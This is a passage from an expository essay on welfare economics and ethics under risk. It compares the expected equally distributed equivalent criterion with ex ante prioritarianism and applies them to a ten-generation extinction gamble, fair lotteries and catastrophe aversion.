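Suppose the living generation shares the fate of the others, with 3 if the gamble succeeds and 0 if it fails. All generations are then equally well off in either case, so the EDE is 3 on success and 0 on failure, and the expected EDE criterion breaks even at a risk of exactly 2/3. The sum still breaks even at 0.423. At a risk of one half, for example, each of the ten generations' expected outcome is 1.5 from the gamble and 1 from the safe course, but the sum is 8.66 for the gamble and 10 for the safe course. The whole gap between 0.423 and 0.667 therefore appears even when there is no inequality between generations.

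Putting the living generation back at 1 in every state creates some inequality. The average utility on success is 2.8, slightly above the EDE of 2.752, and the average in the extinction state is 0.1, compared with an EDE of 0.01. This lowers the break-even under the expected EDE criterion from 0.667 to 0.639. The break-even under the sum does not change, because the living generation contributes the same amount to every state.

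Realized inequality lowers the acceptable risk by 0.028, while the sum lowers it by 0.244. The later generations are equal to one another in both states, and almost all of the sum's reduction comes from applying a curved function to the risk they share. Converting back into utility removes that extra reduction.

The inequality also matters less when there are more later generations, because the single generation at 1 is a smaller share of all generations. The expected EDE criterion breaks even at 0.536 with one later generation, 0.639 with nine and 0.664 with 99, and the figure approaches 2/3 as the number grows. The sum breaks even at 0.423 for any number of later generations.

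A more sharply curved φ widens the gap. If we use the fifth root instead of the square root, the sum's break-even drops to 0.197, while that of the expected EDE criterion drops only to 0.632. Extreme aversion to inequality, however, makes any risk of extinction unacceptable. If the EDE is the utility of the worst-off generation, success is worth only 1, because it leaves the living generation at 1, and extinction is worth 0.

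The expected EDE criterion still differs sharply from the ex ante view when a risk is certain to produce winners and losers. One of Fleurbaey's examples is health insurance in a large population where everyone knows how many people will fall ill but not who. Utility is the logarithm of the product of health and consumption, so extra consumption adds as much to a sick person's utility as to a healthy person's, and nobody wants to buy insurance. An ex ante planner has no objection, since everybody has the same prospects. But the ill end up worse off, so both ex post criteria favour moving consumption to them. The two ex post criteria agree here because the final distribution is known in advance. When a society's overall score is certain, converting it back into utility doesn't change the planner's choice.

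### When other people's prospects matter

Like ex ante prioritarianism, the sum lets a planner ignore anyone whose prospects are the same under every option. This practical advantage is called separability, and the expected EDE criterion generally lacks it.

Fleurbaey and Zuber argue that separability is not attractive when there is risk. In the matrices below, each row is a person and each column is one of two equally likely states. Someone averse to realized inequality should prefer the first prospect to the second, since expected utilities are the same and only the second produces inequality:

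$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{is better than} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The person in the bottom row has the same prospects in both. Under separability, the preference should therefore survive if we give that person some other row, as long as it is again the same in both matrices. Replacing (0, 1) with (1, 0) gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{is better than} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

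Separability now requires ranking the prospect that always produces inequality above the one that never does. The expected EDE criterion gives the two prospects values of ½ and ¼ in the first comparison and ¼ and ½ in the second, so the ranking reverses, as it should. The sum satisfies separability only because it ranks the two prospects equally in both comparisons.

The case for separability is stronger when the unaffected person faces no risk at all. Fleurbaey's example has two people, Ann and Bob, who each have an expected utility of 2 in all four of these prospects:

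| Ann (heads, tails) | Bob (heads, tails) | EDE (heads, tails) | Expected EDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2 |
| 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 2.91, 0.5 | 1.71 |
| 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 1 |

On Fleurbaey's account, the bottom row deserves its low value because the planner already knows that one person will end up with 4 and the other with nothing. The only thing she doesn't know is who will get nothing, which should not matter to her. The value of the row above is harder to defend. Ann gambles alone while Bob keeps a sure 2. The planner learns very little about the final distribution from Bob's presence, yet it lowers the value of Ann's gamble.

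### The utilities of the dead

Fleurbaey points out that the only people who face no risk are those who have died. Suppose the living generation can have either a sure 2 or an even chance of some prize and 0. If the planner counts only this generation, the prize has to be 4 for the two options to be equally good. If she also counts a past generation that had 2, the prize has to be about 5.4, and if the past generation had 8, about 6.1. Under the sum, it has to be 8 in every case. How much risk the living may take thus depends on how well their ancestors lived, even though nothing can change that now.

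In the ten-generation gamble, also counting ten past generations that had 1 each lowers the break-even extinction probability from 0.639 to 0.524. Counting ninety lowers it to 0.442, close to the 0.423 that the sum gives. When most of the people counted have fixed utilities, the average of φ changes little from one state to another. Over such a short range, the inverse of φ is almost a straight line, so applying it no longer removes the caution that φ adds.

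The figure depends on the ratio of secure generations to exposed ones. Counting ninety-nine past generations would leave it at 0.639 if the number of later generations at stake also rose from nine to nine hundred. Still, the expected EDE criterion comes close to the ex ante verdict only if the planner leaves out past generations or expects many more people to live in the future than lived in the past.

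If the planner leaves out the dead, her ranking depends on when she makes it. Suppose the gamble is still open after the living generation has died, and she drops that generation from the count. The remaining nine generations share the same fate, so the break-even extinction risk rises to 2/3. At a risk of 0.65, she would reject the gamble while the first generation was alive and accept it afterwards, although nothing had changed for anyone whose future was at stake. Fleurbaey expects little such inconsistency in practice, because few decisions leave the present generation unaffected. That is less reassuring here, because the gamble affects only later generations.

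He also thinks that some concern about past generations is reasonable, because people find it ominous that their descendants might fall below the standard of their ancestors. Versions of the expected EDE criterion that weight people by rank, with the largest weight on the worst off, reflect this concern. As long as the living are better off than their ancestors in every state, nobody's rank changes, and the planner can judge a risk that the living share by its expected utility alone. She becomes more cautious only if bad luck could put them below their ancestors, a pattern Fleurbaey compares to familiar principles of sustainability. The square root has no such cut-off, so ancestors who were worse off in every state still affect the result.

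Other inequality-averse criteria cannot easily avoid the problem. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a sure 2, and Ann swaps hers for an even chance of 4.01 or 0.01. Her expected utility rises slightly and Bob loses nothing, so it seems that the planner should approve. A sure 2 for both is also better than a shared coin toss that gives both of them 2.99 on heads or 0.99 on tails, because each expects only 1.99 from that toss. It would follow that Ann's gamble is better than the shared toss. But on heads the toss gives each of them 2.99, while the gamble gives Ann 4.01 and Bob 2. On tails the toss gives each of them 0.99, while the gamble gives Ann 0.01 and Bob 2. In both states the toss is far more equal and total utility is only 0.03 lower, so an inequality-averse planner who respects statewise dominance cannot rank the toss below the gamble. Fleurbaey proves that anyone who accepts statewise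 dominance and approves every such gamble must rank prospects by a weighted sum of expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

A less demanding goal is to make the ranking independent of how well off the dead were, without ignoring that they existed. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) proves that an expected EDE criterion can do this only if it is utilitarian or has a special multiplicative form, and the multiplicative form allows strong aversion to inequality only if utilities stay within certain limits. The geometric mean illustrates why multiplication helps. For two generations, it is the square root of the product of their utilities, so a past generation's utility multiplies every option's score by the same factor and cannot change the ranking. But the living generation's prize would have to be 8, as under the sum, so the planner would again reject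 a risk that the living generation would gladly take.

### Writing fair chances into outcomes

Both ex post criteria rank opposite fates and fixed winner equally, so a fair toss adds no value under either. Fleurbaey and Zuber acknowledge this limitation. Under an ex post criterion that takes expected values, outcomes in one state cannot affect how good another state is, unless the utilities already include people's chances.

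Fleurbaey adopts Broome's reply that the outcomes are incompletely described. He cites Broome's *Uncertainty and fairness* (1984) for the view that utilities can incorporate every consideration of fairness. Fleurbaey thinks a criterion should handle concern about inequality explicitly, so he does not want utilities to include it. But he sees no objection to including whether somebody had a chance of winning, because that is a fact about that person alone.

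Suppose, for example, that losing a fair toss leaves someone with a utility of 0.1 instead of 0. The EDE of opposite fates is then

$$\Big(\frac{\sqrt{1}+\sqrt{0.1}}{2}\Big)^2 \approx 0.43$$

in both states, compared with 0.25 for fixed winner. The toss is now better however the coin lands, so a planner can prefer it without violating statewise dominance. Even this small bonus has a large effect, because the square root gives so much weight to utilities near zero.

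It is less clear who should get the bonus. Under same fate, each generation also has a half chance of getting 1. If the bonus is for having had a chance, both generations should get 0.1 on tails, which raises the value of same fate from 0.5 to 0.55. If it is for having been treated on equal terms with a rival, neither should get it, because neither had a rival. Even fixed winner might qualify for the bonus, because, as Fleurbaey observes, such a table could describe Ann's position after she has won an earlier toss, in which case Bob has already had his chance. We cannot tell from the numbers alone whether this is so. Fleurbaey and Zuber note that it is easy to write a formula in which the value of each state depends on the whole prospect, but hard to say what that dependence should be.

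Fleurbaey's version of statewise dominance compares the outcomes in each state by how good each would be if it were certain. This also creates a logical difficulty for outcomes such as "losing after a fair toss", which cannot be certain because a toss that someone is sure to lose is not fair.

Bradley and Stefánsson's theory of chance-sensitive utility gives value to chances themselves and lets the value of an outcome depend on the lottery that produced it. They suggest that chances have diminishing value, like most other goods, so a half chance of a kidney is worth more than half as much as a certain kidney. Giving two patients a half chance each is then worth more in total than giving one patient certainty, so a planner can prefer the coin toss without being averse to inequality. Bradley and Stefánsson had already used this assumption to explain why people avoid gambles with unknown probabilities,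 so they did not invent it to deal with fairness.

One awkward consequence of the theory is that the lottery that does the most good may be biased if the value of chances diminishes faster for one patient than for the other. Bradley and Stefánsson also admit that the theory may be too permissive without further constraints. In *Against Fair Chances*, Eyal rejects the demand the theory is meant to satisfy. He argues that fairness does not apply directly to prospects and that equalizing them has no intrinsic worth. If he is right, an ex post criterion is correct to rank opposite fates and fixed winner equally.

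In the ten-generation gamble, counting fair chances as part of people's utilities does not change the break-even points of 0.639 and 0.423, unless the planner credits people who never exist with having had a chance to exist.

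## Why fairness, rationality and respect for expectations conflict

A planner can toss a fair coin that gives one of two people a utility of 1.1 and leaves the other with 0, or she can give both of them 0.5 for certain:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1.1, 0 | 0, 1.1 | 0.55, 0.55 |
| Sure thing | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Both people expect more from the coin than from the sure thing, so the coin is better by ex ante Pareto. But if φ is the square root, the EDE of 1.1 and 0 is (√1.1 / 2)² = 0.275, whichever person gets the 1.1. The sure thing has an EDE of 0.5, which is higher whether the coin lands heads or tails. It is therefore better by statewise dominance, and the planner cannot satisfy both principles.

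She could avoid the conflict by giving up fairness. A utilitarian takes the coin because its total is 1.1, against 1 for the sure thing. Ex ante prioritarianism also ranks the coin higher, by 1.48 to 1.41, and so violates statewise dominance. The expected EDE criterion ranks the sure thing higher and so violates ex ante Pareto.

The conflict arises with any aversion to inequality, not just the one the square root represents. Any such aversion puts the equally distributed equivalent (EDE) of 1.1 and 0 below their average of 0.55, and any sure amount between the EDE and 0.55 produces the same conflict. Rejecting the independence axiom, as Diamond did, would not remove it. Anyone who wants both fairness and ex ante Pareto must sometimes accept an option that turns out worse in every state.

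### Agreement that information would break

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue for giving up ex ante Pareto. They start from the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision on whether to recommend routine mammograms for women in their forties. The Task Force judged that for each woman the expected harms of testing slightly outweighed the expected benefits, and it recommended against screening. But screening would have helped the women with undetected cancer, who were among those who would end up worst off.

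Their argument uses a simpler, invented case. Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them with a medicine that she is free to use as she likes. One medicine would leave both children with a considerable visual impairment, at a utility of 0.8. The other would leave one child with perfect sight, at 1, and the other with a severe impairment, at 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the lucky one. Each expects 0.825 from the risky medicine, so ex ante Pareto favours it. The argument against it has four premises:

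1. If Teresa knew which child would lose, she ought to choose 0.8 for both.
2. A guardian's approval matters only as a guide to what is really good for the child. Approval that rests on ignorance cannot justify a choice if Teresa knows that better information would undo it.
3. Teresa can work out what she would decide with full information. If Adam is going to win, Bill's informed guardian will object and she will side with Bill. If Bill is going to win, she will side with Adam. Either way, she chooses 0.8 for both.
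4. Someone who knows that she would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state should rank them that way now.

So Teresa should choose 0.8 for both, although each child expects less from it. The first premise requires more aversion to inequality than the square root implies, since the square root gives 1 and 0.65 an EDE of about 0.816, which is more than 0.8. The square root is enough in the coin example because the gap between winner and loser is much wider there.

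Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve defend the second premise with two variations. In the first, Teresa knows that Bill will lose but his guardian does not, and the guardian supports the risky medicine. Teresa cannot justify her choice to Bill by citing that support. In the second, Teresa doesn't know who will lose but could easily find out. She should find out, and if she doesn't, she cannot appeal to the ignorance she shares with the guardian. In the original case she has no way to find out, but she already knows that one child will lose, and an impartial planner doesn't need to know which one.

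The fourth premise, which they call the principle of full information, is statewise dominance stated as advice. It needs some care when an option is good partly because you don't know the outcome. One of their examples is watching a boat race without knowing who will win. To compare this with going for a run, you have to imagine watching in suspense as Oxford wins, and then watching in suspense as Cambridge wins, rather than watching a race whose result you already know.

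Mongin (2017) calls agreement on a conclusion without agreement on the reasons "spurious unanimity" and argues that it has no normative standing. The usual examples involve people with different beliefs, but Fleurbaey extends the objection to people who agree on every probability. For example, Adam's guardian supports a risky medicine because it might benefit Adam, and Bill's guardian supports it because it might benefit Bill, but there is no state in which it benefits both children.

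### Autonomy, fair chances and open futures

If Adam and Bill were adults who understood the odds, overruling their shared wish might seem disrespectful. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that following a poorly informed preference may do little for a person's autonomy. They also argue that autonomy covers only the choices a person has a right to make, and the medicine is Teresa's to give. This second reply is weaker for a government, because it spends the public's money.

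Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve concede more when the decision-maker acts as the agent of the people affected. A doctor advising a patient should not recommend something that she expects to harm the patient. But the officials on the Task Force also have a duty to distribute health fairly. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think the officials would have reason to make screening less burdensome by taking money from services that benefit every woman a little, even if each woman might then expect slightly less overall, if fewer women died early.

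Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a chance of perfect sight does nothing for the losing child's well-being once he has lost. The better reply for a defender of fair lotteries is to count his fair chance as part of the outcome, as Broome proposes. Teresa then has to compare 0.8 for both children with 1 and 0.65 after a fair lottery, and the principle of full information allows her to favour the lottery in both states. In the coin example, the planner would switch to the coin if she thought a fair chance made up for more than about 0.13 of the loser's missing utility. The full-information argument is therefore a reason to reject ex ante Pareto only for someone who judges outcomes by final well-being or gives fair chances little weight.

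Someone might also object that the future is open, so there are not yet any facts to be ignorant of. Fleurbaey answers that risk in practice mostly reflects ignorance of facts, and that even in an open world, someone who knows the final state knows more. The objection weakens the appeal to children's "true" interests, since these may not be settled when Teresa chooses, but it does not affect the inference that one of the two will lose whatever happens.

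It is also unclear what ex ante Pareto requires, because a person's expected utility can depend on how we identify that person. The risky medicine gives Adam an expected utility of 0.825, but it gives "the child who will lose" an expected utility of 0.65. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is incomplete for this sort of reason, and that one way of completing it turns it into a version of utilitarianism.

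### What is left of the Pareto principle

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out a limit to their full-information argument. Suppose Adam is the only patient. Teresa would choose the risky medicine if she knew that he would win, and the safe one if she knew that he would lose. Because her choice would depend on which outcome she learned of, the principle of full information does not apply, and they think she may follow Adam's expected utility. The same reasoning covers any number of people whose outcomes are perfectly correlated.

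The argument therefore does not count against the two weaker principles behind the expected EDE criterion, Pareto for no risk and Pareto for equal risk. The second covers only risks that everyone shares equally.

In *Fair management of social risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016) give a further reason to restrict the principle in this way. Under ordinary ex ante Pareto, a planner must ignore how people's fortunes are linked. If she knows only that two people expect 0.55 each, she cannot tell whether they will win together or whether one will win only if the other loses. When they always win or lose together, she already knows how their fortunes are linked.

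Some people are sceptical even of Pareto for equal risk, because if everyone takes the same risk, bad luck is a disaster for all of them at once. Fleurbaey suspects that they are imagining a disaster that also endangers later generations. His population already includes everyone who matters, so nobody outside it can be harmed. But it is also fixed, so for a risk of extinction his reply works only once the planner has decided what value to enter in the table for people who never exist.

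He also considers a broader principle, under which the planner respects everyone's expectations whenever people keep the same order from best off to worst off in every state. This is compatible with any degree of inequality aversion if the planner weights people by rank. But it doesn't apply to the ten-generation gamble, because the living generation, with its fixed utility of 1, is the worst off if the gamble succeeds and the best off if humanity dies out.

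Another approach is to respect people's prospects only when their odds improve at every level. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) opens with an example involving Bob, who is sure to exist, and Ann, who exists in only one of two states and has a utility of 1 there:

| | State 1: Ann, Bob | State 2: Ann, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First prospect | 1, 1 | does not exist, 7 |
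| Second prospect | 1, 9 | does not exist, 1 |

If the states are equally likely, the second prospect is better for Bob, who gets 1 or 9 instead of 1 or 7, and no different for Ann. But a planner who uses the square root to calculate the EDE among those who exist values the first prospect at 4 and the second at 2.5, because Bob's higher payoff now comes in the state where Ann is poor. The planner would therefore overrule Bob, the only person affected. The paper proves that respecting such improvements, even if only for people who are certain to exist, leads to utilitarianism when combined with statewise dominance and its other axioms.

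### Generations that win or lose together

At an extinction risk of 0.65 in the ten-generation gamble, each later generation expects 1.05 from the gamble and 1 from the safe course, if never existing still counts as 0. A planner who knew the outcome would take the gamble if it were going to succeed and reject it if it were going to fail. A planner who does not know the outcome therefore cannot infer that she would reject the gamble in every state, so she cannot use the full-information argument to overrule the nine generations' shared expectations.

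Changing the numbers doesn't help the planner, as long as the living generation is secure and the later ones share one fate. Suppose all ten generations expect more from some gamble than from the safe course. The living generation gets the same from the gamble in both states, so it must gain in both. The later generations must gain together in at least one state. In that state everyone is better off than on the safe course, so under Pareto for no risk, a planner who knew that state was coming would take the gamble.

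In a borderline case, the planner looks only at the worst-off generation and the living one gains nothing. Success is then exactly as good as the safe course, and extinction is worse. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve extend their principle to such cases, saying one should avoid an option that might be worse with full information and would never be better. Under the extended principle, this planner should refuse any risk of extinction. Fleurbaey had earlier called this stronger form of dominance much less compelling, because the options may tie in the state that occurs. If success also raised the living generation even slightly, from 1 to 1.01, the planner could no longer infer that the gamble is never better.

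At a risk of 0.65, the expected EDE criterion still rejects the gamble that the later generations prefer, valuing it at 0.97 and the safe course at 1. This must be because of the inequality between them and the living generation, whose utility stays at 1. Fleurbaey admits that this is harder to defend than overruling Adam and Bill. When one group is safe and all the others share a risk, those others all gain or all lose together, so the objection that somebody is certain to lose no longer applies.

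Still, Fleurbaey's theorem about weighted sums means that a planner who accepts statewise dominance and is averse to inequality must sometimes overrule such a group. If she counts only the ten generations, she overrules it when the extinction risk is between 0.639 and 0.667, which is a modest concession to fairness. If she also counts ninety past generations, the range starts at 0.442. The full-information argument does not support that much extra caution.

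The living generation is a separate case because it can do well when later ones do badly, or the reverse. For example, a hazard might be certain to strike in exactly one of two generations' lifetimes, leaving that generation at 0 and the other at 1.1. Costly protection for both would leave each at 0.5. As in the coin example, which has the same numbers, the planner knows that without protection one generation will be badly off while the other prospers. Here the full-information argument does justify overruling what both generations expect.

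### Three ways out

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2025) start from a broader impossibility result in *Universal social welfare orderings and risk*. When it is uncertain what people will receive, whether they will exist and what they will prefer, no ranking of policies meets minimal requirements of fairness, social rationality and respect for people's preferences before the risk resolves. Fleurbaey and Zuber explore three ways to avoid this conflict.

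To apply them to extinction, we need to separate how well off people are from how they feel about risk. Let the 1 and the 3 in the ten-generation gamble measure how well off a generation is when nothing is uncertain. A generation that is neutral about risk considers the gamble as good as a sure 3(1 − p) and accepts extinction risks of up to 0.667. A more cautious generation might average the square roots of the possible outcomes. It would then consider the gamble as good as a sure 3(1 − p)² and accept risks of up to 0.423.

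**Dropping ex ante Pareto.** The planner finds the EDE in each state and takes its expected utility, with a utility function for society that the authors call arbitrary. The expected EDE criterion belongs to this family, and so does the sum:

| Society's utility from an EDE | Break-even extinction probability |
|---|---|
| The EDE itself | 0.639 |
| Its square root | 0.423 |
| Its logarithm | 0.180 |

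Inequality aversion is the same in all three rows. Someone who takes this approach still has to decide how cautious society should be about risks that everyone shares. Pareto for equal risk would determine this if all generations had the same attitude to risk, but nothing else in the family does.

This route also changes what the living should pay for safety. Fleurbaey and Zuber worked out the general pattern in their 2016 paper. Take two generations of equal size that are neutral about risk, with the living one at 1 and a 10 per cent chance that a catastrophe strikes the later one. Using the square root for inequality, the most the living should give up to cut that chance by one percentage point is as follows:

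| Later generation, normally / in a catastrophe | Utilitarian | Expected EDE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0.25 | 0.75% | 0.90% |
| 4 / 1 | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| 3 / 0 | 3.0% | 2.5% |

Concern for equality leads the living to give up more to spare their successors a life worse than their own, and less to protect a life better than their own. In the last row, where extinction counts as 0, the later generation would be richer than the living in one state and worse off in the other. With these numbers, the reduction for the richer state is larger than the increase for the worse one, so concern for equality lowers the total amount the living give up.

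**Dropping expected utility for society.** The planner can instead replace each generation's prospect with the sure level of well-being that the generation would consider equally good, and then apply fairness to those levels. In the ten-generation gamble, all nine later generations have the same prospect and the living one is unaffected, so the break-even depends on how cautious the later generations are and not on how much the planner dislikes inequality. It is 0.667 if they are neutral about risk and 0.423 if they are as cautious as a square-root function implies. But if people are neutral about risk, this planner accepts the coin toss in the opening example, even though the distribution is worse whether the coin lands heads or tails.

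**Letting attitudes to risk fix comparisons between people.** The utility functions that describe people's choices between gambles can also measure how much a gain is worth to one person compared with another, even when there is no risk. The simplest such ranking adds up those utilities. Its break-evens for the gamble are again 0.667 and 0.423. It also removes the opening conflict, because it makes society no more averse to inequality than people are to risk. If the two people are neutral about risk, the planner chooses the coin toss and does not consider an outcome of 1.1 and 0 unfair. If they have square-root utility, they would both prefer the sure 0.5 themselves.

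But an attitude to gambling seems a poor guide to what someone is owed. *Fair management of social risk* points out that when attitudes differ, a society that adds up these utilities can prefer inequality to equality. For example, two people might each have an income of 1, with utility equal to the square root of income for the first and to income itself for the second. Moving 0.1 from the first to the second then raises total utility from 2 to about 2.05. A different scale for each person's utility would change the answer, and economists have proposed several. In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber trace one of them to Edgeworth, who counted the smallest differences that people can notice as equally valuable for everyone.

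### When people disagree about risk

Attitudes to risk also create problems for a planner who has given up most of ex ante Pareto. In *Fair management of social risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber consider a slight extension of Pareto for equal risk. It also respects unanimous preferences between an equally shared risk and a sure distribution, even an unequal one. The extension seems mild because, if everyone prefers the shared risk, then so do even the most cautious of those who would be best off under the sure distribution.

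Suppose cautious Ann considers a shared gamble as good as a sure 1, while bold Bob considers it as good as a sure 3. The planner must then treat the gamble as equal to Ann having 1 and Bob having 3 for certain. With the square root, the gamble's value is the EDE of 1 and 3, which is 1.87.

This rule satisfies statewise dominance but can still lead to incoherent choices. The following example adds numbers to one of theirs. There are three equally likely states, and within each state everyone gets the same amount. Ann is so cautious that she judges a gamble by its worst outcome, while Bob judges it by its average outcome.

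| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Worth to Ann | Worth to Bob | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.46 |
| Volatile | 0 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1.25 |

The planner prefers the steady option. Suppose she then learns whether state 3 is the true one. If it is, the volatile option is better, by 3 to 2. If it isn't, the steady option is worth 1 to Ann and 2 to Bob, the volatile option is worth 0 to Ann and 6 to Bob, and the volatile option is again better, by 1.5 to 1.46. So she will switch to the volatile option whatever she learns. If she foresees this, she will accept a slightly worse version of the steady option now to avoid choosing after the news.

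To prevent this, Fleurbaey and Zuber require society to obey expected utility theory. They also require that the ranking of sure distributions not depend on people's attitudes to risk, and that transfers from better-off to worse-off people never make things worse. Assuming that one person is at least as risk-averse as everybody else, they prove that only maximin meets all these requirements. Under maximin, each state is worth whatever its worst-off person has, and the planner weighs the states as the most risk-averse person would. In the example, the planner would prefer the steady option both at the start and after learning that state 3 is not the true one.

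Under maximin, the planner would again refuse any risk of extinction in the ten-generation gamble, but Fleurbaey and Zuber do not insist on maximin. Someone who rejects it can accept the incoherent choices or return to plain Pareto for equal risk. Returning to plain Pareto seems to sacrifice less. Fleurbaey and Zuber acknowledge that a choice everyone approves under the extended principle may still leave some people better off and others worse off once the risk resolves, which cannot happen when everyone shares the same risk under both options. But under plain Pareto, society has to weight people's attitudes to risk, and the theorem for that case does not specify the weights. If everyone has the same attitude, the extended principle adds nothing and gives no reason to move towards maximin.

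Disagreement about risk makes even one person's well-being hard to measure. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, by Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), describes a tension between rationality, respect for individual preferences and a principle about information. Such a tension arises if attitudes to risk don't affect how well off people are when nothing is uncertain. Suppose Ann and Bob face an even chance of both having 4 or both having 0, and Ann is now less cautious, valuing each amount by its square root. Bob considers the gamble as good as a sure 2, and Ann considers it as good as a sure 1, so respect for their preferences puts Bob ahead. But they are equally well off in each state, so by the reasoning behind statewise dominance they should be equally well off now.

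A planner who wants to respect later generations' preferences about an extinction risk would have to know how they feel about risk, but can't ask them because they don't exist. In *Fair intergenerational decision making*, Zuber models uncertainty about what future people will prefer as uncertainty about who they will be.

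## Whether it matters that all generations share one fate

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two generations fare well, and they either share the same fate or have opposite fates. Ex ante prioritarianism ranks these two prospects equally, while the expected equally distributed equivalent (EDE) criterion prefers the same fate. But if the toss decides whether two later generations exist, only the same-fate prospect can leave no later generation at all, and some researchers think a society should try to avoid that.

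### Deaths that come together

Researchers first studied this question for accidents and other public hazards. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, defined two attitudes a government might have towards these hazards. Catastrophe avoidance means preferring a small loss of life to a larger but less likely one with the same expected number of deaths. For example, a government with this attitude would prefer a 1-in-10 chance of 10 deaths to a 1-in-100 chance of 100 deaths. Risk equity means preferring to spread a given total risk more evenly over individuals.

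Risk equity conflicts with avoiding catastrophes. Suppose one person faces a 20 per cent risk of death and another faces none. There is a 20 per cent chance of one death and no chance of two. If the government instead gives each of them an independent 10 per cent risk, the expected number of deaths is still 0.2, but there is now an 81 per cent chance of no deaths, an 18 per cent chance of one and a 1 per cent chance of two. Equalising the risks makes both no deaths and two deaths more likely. A government that favours risk equity must therefore prefer a more uncertain number of deaths when the expected number is the same, while one that wants to avoid catastrophes should leave the whole risk with one person.

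Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent, which is rarely true of catastrophes. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extend it to dependent risks and work out when more correlation makes a risk more catastrophic. Some kinds of dependence remove the conflict between equalizing risks and avoiding catastrophe. For example, if a coin decides which of two people dies, their risks are equal and they cannot both die.

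Fishburn examined six equity axioms for a society of two people in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984) and identified which are compatible with one another. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), Keeney and Winkler distinguished the equity of the process that exposes people to death from the equity of the deaths themselves, which is close to the distinction between ex ante and ex post equity.

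Even when everyone has the same chance of dying, we can still choose whether people share the same fate. *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2009) gives the example of four passengers on a sinking boat with a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can draw lots for the two places or let all four board, in which case the lifeboat has an even chance of sinking with everyone in it. Either way, each passenger has a half chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is two. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes would draw lots, while someone who thinks it fairer for people to share a fate would let everyone board.

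### A formula that allows either attitude

Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, apply the question to generations. Extinction prevents people from existing, so they look at how many generations ever live instead of how many people die. They give never existing a utility of 0. Like Harsanyi, they assume that individuals and the planner both obey expected utility theory, but they weaken his unanimity premise. Their planner has to meet three conditions:

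- Restricted Pareto: she follows everyone's expectations when each generation's risk is independent of the others'. When risks are linked, she may depart from them.
- Independence of the utilities of the dead: how well past generations lived does not affect how she ranks the prospects of later ones.
- Anonymity: when nothing is uncertain, it makes no difference which generation has which utility.

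The planner must then score each possible history by

$$U = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(1 - \prod_t (1 - \varepsilon u_t)\Big),$$

where $u_t$ is generation $t$'s utility and $\varepsilon u_t$ is always below 1. As ε approaches zero, the formula becomes the utilitarian sum.

Two generations are enough to show where the product comes from. If the second generation's utility is certain, only the first bears any risk, so by restricted Pareto the planner must rank its prospects as it does. Her score must therefore be a straight line in $u_1$, and for the same reason it must be a straight line in $u_2$. Anonymity requires her to treat the two alike. Apart from the choice of scale, this leaves only

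$$U = u_1 + u_2 - \varepsilon u_1u_2.$$

With three generations, the score can also include a term in $u_1u_2u_3$. The size of this term is fixed by the requirement that once the first generation is dead, its utility must not change how the planner ranks the prospects of the other two. That utility can therefore only multiply the score of everything that comes later by a common factor, which has to be $1-\varepsilon u_1$. Repeating this argument for each generation gives the product. If the planner also had to respect expectations when risks are linked, ε would have to be zero.

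The last term in the two-generation formula shows what ε does. If ε is positive, a gain to one generation is worth less when the other is doing well, so the planner wants at least one of them to do well in every state. If ε is negative, a gain is worth more when the other is doing well, so she wants them to succeed together. The coin-toss prospects score as follows:

| Prospect | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0 | ε = −0.1 | Expected EDE |
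|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fate | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 | ½ |
| Opposite fates | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ |
| Fixed winner | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ |

When ε is positive, the formula ranks "same fate" last, whereas the expected EDE criterion ranks it first. "Opposite fates" and "fixed winner" tie for every ε, so the formula does not rank an option higher for giving generations a fair chance.

Bommier and Zuber prove that a positive ε is equivalent to catastrophe avoidance and that a negative ε allows for risk equity. They measure the strength of catastrophe avoidance by εu. If every generation has a utility of 1 and ε is 0.1, each further generation adds 10 per cent less to the score than the one before it. A planner who values each further generation less than the last will avoid gambling on how many there are.

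The formula also determines when she overrules people. Suppose two generations can each have 0.5 for certain or take an even chance of 1.02 and 0, from which each expects 0.51. At ε = 0.1, the planner's score depends on how the two risks are linked:

| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| A sure 0.5 for each | 0.975 |
| One coin decides for both | 0.968 |
| Each tosses its own coin | 0.994 |
| One wins and the other loses | 1.020 |

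The planner lets the generations gamble if they toss separate coins, but not if they all share one toss. Pareto for equal risk, which the expected EDE criterion satisfies, requires her to respect their expectations when they share a toss. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's full-information argument doesn't support her either, because it allows a planner to overrule people when somebody is certain to lose, and she ranks the option with a certain loser highest.

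### The gamble with a longer future

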